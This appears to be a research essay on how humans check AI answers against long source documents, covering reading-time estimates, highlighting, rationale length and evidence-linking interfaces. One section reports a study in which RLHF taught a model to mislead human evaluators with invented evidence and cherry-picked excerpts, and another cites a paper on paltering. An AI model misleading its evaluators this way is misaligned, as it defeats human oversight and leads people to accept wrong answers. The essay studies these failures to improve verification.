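- Input length is the amount of source material behind the answer. Her original contract has 140 pages.
- Excerpt length is how much of that material the screen shows her. Clause 14.2 has 11 words.
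- Rationale length is how much text the model writes in support of the answer. The rationale she saw has 30 words.
- The number of places is how many separate parts of the source the right answer depends on. Hers depends on two, clause 14.2 and Schedule 6.

A long source doesn't always make an answer hard to check. If the AI wrongly claims that clause 14.2 of a contract requires 90 days' notice, an expert can refute it by reading one line, whether the contract has 2 pages or 140. The length of the source matters when the expert has to find something that nobody has pointed her to.

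### Four minutes for 55 pages

In the study by Worledge and colleagues, staff at a Los Angeles court receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check a 55-page case against more than a dozen requirements, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each requirement.

This section assumes that a page holds 250 words and that an attorney reads 272 words a minute. The page figure is a guess, since filings mix dense text with forms and account tables. The reading speed is close to published averages. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021) measured 269 words a minute for silent reading. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found a slower average of 238 for non-fiction.

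reading time = 55 pages × 250 words ÷ 272 words a minute ≈ 51 minutes

At Brysbaert's speed, reading it would take 58 minutes. The table shows how far different readers would get at 272 words a minute if they spent all their time reading.

| Reader | Minutes per case | Pages read | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court attorney | 4 | 4.4 | 8% |
| Law student in the experiment, at the time limit | 10 | 10.9 | 20% |
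| Research assistant who annotated the cases | 14.1 | 15.3 | 28% |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the guess about page length, because someone could read the whole file in four minutes only if its pages averaged about 20 words.

The last row suggests that even the annotations used to score the students came from selective reading, which is a small problem for the experiment. But each case had three annotators, which should have caught many of the mistakes.

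Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed corrected paperwork first. The audit can't show how many of these defects were missed for lack of time, because court staff also lacked the explicit checklist used in the audit.

The students had more than twice as much time as the court's attorneys. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter limit might make unaided reviewers less thorough, so the tool could do more to help people catch defects. It might also save less time, since both groups could use all the time they had.

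### Why omissions matter more in a long document

When the material is too long to read in full, an attorney can use experience to select what to read, or a program can select it by searching. Either way, the selection limits which errors the reader can find.

An AI answer may misstate something in the source, like the answer that put a Scottish study in Alberta, or omit something that matters, such as Schedule 6. To catch a misstatement, a reader needs the source passage on the same point, which a search will usually find. Omissions are harder to catch because the answer doesn't mention the passage the reader needs, so nothing on the screen suggests what to look for. The longer the source, the more pages that passage could be on. In the checking model from the previous section, doubling the length of the contract might lengthen the lawyer's search from 30 minutes to 60, which is more than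 the 48 minutes it is worth to her, while reading the excerpt would still take two minutes.

Some answers also depend on something being absent from the source. For example, "The client may leave now" is correct only if no clause in the contract delays the client's right to leave, and an excerpt can't prove that no such clause exists. By contrast, the sentence in Schedule 6 is enough to support the answer "The client must wait three years."

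*EviGen* (2026) presents a system that explains clinical predictions and handles long health records by selecting observations from them. A language model writes a rationale from those observations alone, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the record. The paper argues that a clinician can then review the rationale without reading the whole record, and rightly describes checking an ordinary rationale against all of it as "often impractical". But the clinician would be checking whether the reasoning fits the selected observations, and would have no way of noticing an important one that the system had left out.

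*To Believe or Not To Believe* cites an earlier study in which people who used retrieved passages worked faster than people with the full text but were more likely to miss key information.

### Answers that draw on several places

Suppose a search finds any given relevant passage 92% of the time, about as often as the best method found the right section in the clinical guidelines. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of finding every passage falls quickly as the number of places grows:

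| Places the answer depends on | Chance that the search finds all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 43% |

The lawyer's chances are probably lower than the 85% for two places, because Schedule 6 shares no words with her question. Showing more passages would help, but they would take longer to read. Ten passages of 80 words take about three minutes, which is most of the time a court attorney has for an entire case.

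A rationale can combine ten passages from the source in one short paragraph. This saves a lot of reading but replaces the source's wording with the model's. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), which draws on interviews with legal experts, warns that even a minor omission or rewording, such as "will" in place of "shall", can matter in law. Checking the paragraph properly also means going back to all ten passages. In an exploratory analysis in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, rationales raised acceptance more for lists and summaries than for single facts, possibly because of this extra work.

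### Highlighting a text instead of shortening it

Highlighting marks the parts of a text that seem worth reading but leaves the rest on the screen, so the reader can still find what the highlights miss. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. In their main experiment, 1,337 crowdworkers classified research abstracts and Amazon reviews, for example by whether a paper described technology for online social interaction.

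Other crowdworkers had picked most of the highlighted passages as reasons for their own answers, so the highlights are closer to source excerpts than to highlights that show what influenced a model. Two researchers had rated how useful each passage was. Participants saw no AI answer, so the experiment shows how highlights affect reading, but not how well people catch AI errors.

Good highlights often saved time but didn't measurably improve accuracy, and misleading ones could greatly reduce it. On the question about social technology, the workers' combined F1 score was 71.7% without highlights, 72.5% to 74.4% with good ones, and 17.8% to 55.1% with misleading ones.

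Ramírez and colleagues also compared long and short documents. The long ones were more than three times the length of the short ones, but people took only one to five seconds longer to decide on them. On the social-technology question, people with highlights spent less time on long abstracts than on short ones. The researchers suggest that people rely more on highlights when a document is longer. This is plausible, but they inferred it from decision times and accuracy, since nobody recorded which words people read.

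A second experiment used only long abstracts and showed six on each page. Highlights cut the median time per abstract from 23.4 seconds to 13.1, and median accuracy was 67% with or without them. At 272 words a minute, a person can read about 60 words in 13 seconds and about 100 in 23. The abstracts probably had more than 300 words, so even people without highlights were skipping most of the text. The two groups may have differed, because 41% of the workers offered highlights took up the task, compared with 23% of the others. All of these texts were short by professional standards. The longest abstracts had 4,000 characters, or two to three pages at 250 words a page.

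The researchers also tried highlights chosen by software, but only 18% to 62% of the passages were useful, depending on the program and the question. One program, built to answer questions by quoting a text, searched for a matching passage even when the paper was unrelated to the question. A long document makes this failure more likely because it nearly always contains something that looks relevant.

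In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), AI highlights helped law students more than AI summaries did. The 206 students answered questions about three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, with highlights, a one-sentence summary, both, or neither. Highlights cut their time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries made no measurable difference. Students with both were faster than students with neither, but slower than those with highlights alone.

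The summaries probably failed because they were too short for the questions. One covered only the claim that the defendant had used false information to try to collect a debt, but one question was about the state where the company had an address for service. Students had to search the complaint for the answer, with no help from the summary on where to look. A longer summary might have worked better.

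The experiment couldn't test whether students caught AI errors, because the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints they considered, 58 met that standard. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), a companion study with the same participants, found that highlights didn't change the share of time students gave to each section of a complaint. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the students didn't simply skip the sections with fewer highlights.

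Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints for correctness and writing quality. Highlights cut the average time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. This task is much closer to catching AI errors, but the test had only two participants and no numerical measure of quality, so it is unclear whether they checked just as well in less time or checked less.

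### Judging answers about stories too long to read

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a 5,000-word story. A person can read about 8% of the story in that time, the same share of a debt case that a court attorney has time to read.

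The study came out before ChatGPT, and fourteen freelance writers wrote all the arguments in it. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and supported either the right or the wrong answer. The writers picked one to three short quotations to back up each argument, and they earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer. Some readers saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some also saw both the quotations and the arguments for both answers. Readers could click a quotation to go to its place in the story.

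Parrish and colleagues group the questions by who had found the wrong answer tempting and report accuracy for each of the three groups. The first row covers about half of the questions.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People short of time and people who had read the story | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
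| Only people short of time | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only people who had read the story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations helped by 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding arguments didn't help further. People who reported in a survey afterwards that they had read the quotations had been more accurate than people who didn't. Whether they reported reading the arguments made no significant difference.

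This is encouraging for source excerpts, but unlike the lawyer, those readers saw the evidence for both answers, in quotations picked by writers who knew the whole story. In the contract case, a system that searches only for support for its own answer wouldn't show the lawyer clause 14.2 and Schedule 6 side by side.

In pilot rounds, readers did about equally well with time limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Reading the whole story would take about 18 minutes, so an extra half-minute adds little. In the main experiment, the typical reader finished before the 90-second limit.

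In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took questions from the same collection and used a language model to argue for the answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train models on human approval. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the first model towards answers the second scores highly. If people tend to approve answers that only look right, the model may learn to write more of them.

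The researchers recruited 35 people online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes to judge an answer and its argument, with the passage on screen. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), or perhaps 3,800 words. A person can read about a fifth of that in three minutes.

Training on human judgements of arguments about such passages raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training on more general preferences between chatbot answers raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model itself barely became more accurate in either case. Someone who tossed a coin would have rejected half of the wrong answers, but after training, people rejected only about a third of them. (The researchers counted "50% sure" as a rejection, so these figures slightly flatter the readers.)

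The trained model's arguments lacked some of the flaws that people use to catch errors. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. It also sometimes picked real excerpts from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made the error hard to spot even for people who checked the passage.

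Wen and colleagues didn't vary the length of the passages, so their experiment can't show that length made people easier to mislead. A similar effect appeared in a task with no long source. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each short computer program, and training the model raised the share of faulty programs they accepted from 29.6% to 47.9%. Time pressure can't fully explain the effect, because the people whose judgements supplied the first training signal had no time limit. A long source probably adds to the problem by making a persuasive argument harder to test, but nobody has measured by how much.

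The reading task used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny and old by current standards. Later work suggests the same thing but doesn't repeat the test on people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction with a model's answers but also made several kinds of misleading language more common, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The paper measured how often such language appeared, not how many wrong answers people accepted.

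### How long should a rationale be?

A longer rationale gives the reader more statements to check, but it may also look better supported. Parrish and colleagues found that readers chose an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length didn't indicate which answer was right. Readers who saw the arguments were also 4.2 points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quotation supporting it.

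In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rationale length and missed errors together. Twenty-four professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and consulting each judged 15 AI responses to critical-thinking questions, such as whether a statement depends on a given assumption. Each response gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight of the responses were right and seven were wrong. The participants were used to analytical work but weren't domain experts, because the questions were outside their fields.

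| Length of the response | Estimated chance of catching an error | 95% confidence interval | Estimated chance of accepting a right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Medium | 0.54 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Long | 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.49 | 0.80 |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length responses may be a "sweet spot". The confidence intervals for errors all overlap, so the true values could be much closer together than the estimates, though there could still be a real difference. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that chance alone would seldom produce a gap as large as the one between medium and short responses, but could more easily produce the one between medium and long.

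The bigger problem is that only seven wrong responses were spread across three lengths. If one medium-length response contained an obvious error, it could account for much of the apparent advantage. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder than others, but with so few wrong responses it can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the question. It also doesn't separately account for some participants being better at the task than others.

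The responses also covered a narrow range of lengths, from 42 to 150 words. The researchers sorted them into thirds afterwards instead of writing short, medium and long versions of the same response. At 272 words a minute, the shortest takes about 9 seconds to read and the longest about 33. These results provide no evidence about two-page rationales or the long reasoning traces that some models produce.

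The kind of error also affects checking. Friedman and colleagues made each response wrong by changing only its conclusion, so readers could catch the error by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning. Some did, including one who described a response in which "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But even at medium length, people missed nearly half of these errors.

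The lawyer's rationale has no such switch. Its conclusion follows from its reasons, but one of the reasons is false. Changing the rationale's length would change how long she takes to read it, but she would still have to search the same 140 pages to check the sentence "It sets no minimum term".

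## Formats that combine evidence with reasoning

The sentence "It sets no minimum term" is hard to check partly because nothing on the lawyer's screen connects it to the contract. Clause 14.2 itself doesn't show how the AI got from the clause to the answer. Some newer designs show both the source and the reasoning and mark the connections between them. In earlier experiments, just adding a one-sided rationale to source material tended to make people accept more wrong answers. Linking the two might work better if the links lead people to compare them.

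### Three ways to link an answer to its source

Highlighted Chain of Thought uses colours to link a generated rationale to the text it draws on. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, describe the steps:

1. The model repeats the question, along with any passage that came with it, and puts numbered tags around the key facts.
2. It writes its reasoning and puts a tag with the same number around each phrase that uses one of those facts.
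3. A program turns the tags into colours, so a fact and the phrases that use it look alike.

In the lawyer's rationale, "30-day notice period" would have the same colour as "thirty days' written notice" in clause 14.2. "It sets no minimum term" would have no colour, because nothing in the contract matches it. She could take the missing colour as a warning, but a sentence that merely draws a conclusion might have no colour either.

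PaperTrail, a system for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers, shows claims and evidence in a separate panel. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built it to work like this:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model breaks each paper into short claims that a reader could verify. A program attaches sentences with similar meanings as evidence.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model breaks the answer into claims too.
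3. The system selects the paper claims that bear on the question and matches them to claims in the answer.
4. The panel shows matched paper claims on teal cards and relevant claims that the answer left out on red cards.

The red cards are meant for problems like the lawyer's. If a similar system had processed her contract, the sentence in Schedule 6 could have appeared in red, but only if the first step extracted it and the third step identified it as relevant. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the extraction step recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked, so it can miss some claims before any search begins.

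Evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, gives no recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, using the example of a doctor examining a skin lesion. The system rules out unlikely conditions, lists a few plausible ones such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and shows the evidence for and against each so that the doctor can decide. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a milder version that keeps the AI's advice but shows radiologists the evidence for and against it.

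For the lawyer, the options would be "may leave now" and "must wait". Clause 14.2 would appear under the first. To fill in the second, the system would have to look for a passage that delays the right to leave.

### Faster checking, but more missed errors

Nguyen and colleagues tested highlighted reasoning on 63 undergraduate and graduate students. They took 120 AI answers, half of them wrong, to arithmetic problems and reading questions, and made a second version of each by removing the highlights, so the group with highlights and the group without read the same words. Each student judged ten answers, without scratch paper and with at most two minutes per answer.

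| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Highlights cut checking time by nearly 25%, but students who saw them accepted far more wrong answers. They also accepted more right answers, though this increase was smaller. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that chance could explain the increase for right answers but is unlikely to explain the increase for wrong ones.

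The gap is probably exaggerated because Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as rejected if the student ran out of time. Students without highlights were slower, so some of the errors they were credited with catching may have been time-outs. But this can't easily explain the whole difference. Suppose every right answer rejected by students without highlights was a time-out, time-outs were equally common on wrong answers, and students with highlights had none. Students without highlights would still have caught about 65% of the wrong answers they finished judging, compared with 55% for the other group.

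The errors that students missed show how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals an American football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The AI answered two. The passage described two but later mentioned a third, which ended the game, and the AI hadn't highlighted it.

In another case, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can show where the numbers in a calculation came from, but not whether the multiplication is right.

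Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would raise people's overall accuracy by about three percentage points across a range of tests. On their figures, highlights improve overall accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. But people with highlights also miss more errors. If the AI were right on 90 answers out of 100, they would accept about five more right answers and nearly two more wrong ones. Highlights would then do more harm than good if a missed error were more than about three times as bad as a needless rejection, as it probably is for a termination clause or a diagnosis.

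### Highlights that match the question to the passage

An older experiment, in *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), used highlights differently, to link the question to the passage. It got a better result on wrong answers, though a modest one. If the question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, a QED explanation picks out the sentence that contains the answer, Hayao Miyazaki, and pairs "the film howl's moving castle" in the question with the film's title in that sentence. The remaining step is to check that "written and directed by" implies "wrote".

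These pairs can expose an error. If the question had been about the novel, the same highlights would have paired a novel with a film, and a reader might have noticed that they aren't the same thing. (The novel is by Diana Wynne Jones.)

The participants, 354 untrained raters in the United States, judged answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Half of the answers were wrong, and the raters knew the approximate proportion. All of them saw the passage with the answer highlighted.

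| Also highlighted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.4% | 44.6% (derived) |
| The sentence containing the answer | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| That sentence and the matching phrases | 90.6% | 49.7% |

The five-point gain over no extra highlighting is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2.6-point gain over highlighting just the sentence could be. Even with the matching phrases highlighted, raters accepted half of the wrong answers.

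Highlights may be safer when they link the question, rather than the reasoning, to the source, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this. The students read a full rationale with or without colours, while the raters had no rationale. People also made the QED highlights by hand, to imitate a system that reasons this way. A real model that had confused the novel with the film might not have highlighted the mismatch so clearly.

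### Researchers who trusted the AI less but edited no more

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. All but two had advanced degrees, but none knew the papers in the test well. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a chatbot that showed verbatim source excerpts when they clicked on a sentence.

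| | PaperTrail | Source excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (out of 7) | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Similarity of final text to the AI draft (1 = no edits) | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Confidence in the result (out of 7) | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Usability score | 4.48 | 5.05 |

People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail and found the tool less usable, and both differences were statistically significant. They left about as much of the AI's text unchanged and rated the two tasks as about equally demanding, with no statistically significant difference in either. The extra burden therefore showed up in the usability scores but not in the workload ratings.

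More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and the four papers came to at least 44 pages. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another made no edits and spent the time asking the chatbot questions. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to process a new question, and one person called the responses "excruciatingly slow", although prepared questions with instant answers were also available. Some people also found the screen cluttered. The suggested time was the same for both interfaces, and longer sessions might have revealed a difference between them.

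This experiment can't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone catch errors, because nobody assessed the quality of the edits. The similarity score also doesn't reflect how important an edit is. Replacing one false 15-word sentence in a 300-word draft would lower it by only about 0.05, even though that could be the most important edit. People who left the draft alone weren't necessarily careless. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on PaperTrail to alert them to problems.

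Lower trust doesn't fill this gap in the evidence. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed AI reasoning about moral scenarios. Participants' reported trust was closely tied to whether they agreed with the AI's verdict, but not to whether they noticed the errors. The NASA researchers may have become warier for good reasons, or because they disliked a slow and crowded interface.

### Arguments for and against several legal provisions

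The strongest result for a combined format comes from an experiment on reporting illegal social media posts. For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) recruited 450 people in Germany through an online platform and divided them into three equal groups. Participants looked through a feed containing two illegal posts and chose which provision of German law each one broke. One group had no AI, another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none recommended.

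For the two groups with AI, the help was right on one of the illegal posts and wrong on the other.

| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, 111 of 150 people chose the right provision when given arguments for and against, compared with 69 of 150 when given a single suggestion, a difference of 28 percentage points. The paper also reports an odds ratio of 10.96 (95% confidence interval 4.35 to 27.65), but this applies only to near misses, in which the AI favoured a wrong provision that was close to the right one. Across all errors, the odds of choosing correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about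 2.8 with the arguments and 0.85 with the suggestion, a ratio of about 3.3.

For example, one post called refugees "an infestation", which counts as incitement to hatred. Classifying it as incitement to crime would be a near miss, classifying it as defamation of a religion would be an overbroad error, and placing it under a privacy law about photographs would be an out-of-scope error. The published coefficients imply odds ratios of about 4.4 for overbroad errors and 0.8 for out-of-scope ones. Sekwenz and colleagues report an advantage for every kind of error, but these figures suggest it disappeared for the most obvious ones, probably because people could already see that a privacy law didn't fit. The design seems to help most with plausible errors, which are also the ones professionals are most likely to miss.

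When the AI was wrong, its arguments gave the wrong provision the strongest support, and some of the others had only weak or placeholder text. People still mostly chose correctly. Comparing the options may have made them think harder. Or, with no recommendation to follow, many may have relied on their own judgement and paid little attention to the AI. Their accuracy differed by only 8 points between right and wrong AI help, compared with 41 points for people who saw one suggestion. The accuracy comparisons leave out the group without AI, so they can't show whether the arguments were better than no help.

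The format also had drawbacks. People took about 16% longer when the AI was right, although the evidence for this difference is borderline. Their accuracy on those posts was 4.7 points lower, which could be due to chance. If the drop is real and the AI is wrong on 10 posts out of 100, the arguments would prevent about three mistakes on those 10 and cause about four on the other 90. Participants had to explain their reports in writing, and their explanations were no better with either kind of AI help than without it.

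For overbroad errors, 91.7% of people who saw the arguments chose a severe action such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no evidence that the arguments made people more restrained.

### What the reader ends up comparing

Of the designs tested here, highlighted reasoning does the most to make an answer look checked without making the reader check it. Readers can very easily check whether a coloured phrase matches the fact with the same colour. In the lawyer's case it would match, because the notice period is 30 days, but she would have confirmed something that was never in doubt.

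Layout can direct readers' attention to the reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants identified the exact faulty step 85.2% of the time when they saw the reasoning as an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% for ordinary text. The graph should help with errors inside the reasoning, such as the bad multiplication, but it wouldn't help with a missing clause.

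Experts may also benefit more from a format that directs them to the material. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlights had no notable effect. With only the AI's suggestion, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Tutors also did better than the online participants when shown highlights, with or without reasoning. When reasoning was the only support, the two groups didn't differ significantly. This is a reason to be careful about showing experts a rationale with nothing to check it against, though it doesn't prove that reasoning cancels out expertise.

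PaperTrail does prompt readers to compare the answer with the source, and it is the only one of these designs that lists what the answer left out. Its weakness is the work of opening and reading the cards. Evaluative AI makes comparison harder to avoid because it gives no recommended answer to accept, but people may compare the arguments with each other instead of with the source. That mattered little for the illegal posts, which were a sentence or two long and on the screen. With a 140-page contract, the lawyer could weigh two well-written arguments without ever reading Schedule 6.

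She would probably do better with contract passages for each option, just as readers of the 5,000-word stories did better with quotations for both answers. But if a search missed Schedule 6, she would see clause 14.2 under "may leave now" and nothing under "must wait". Seeing the gap, she might search the contract herself, or she might assume that the system had already searched and found nothing.
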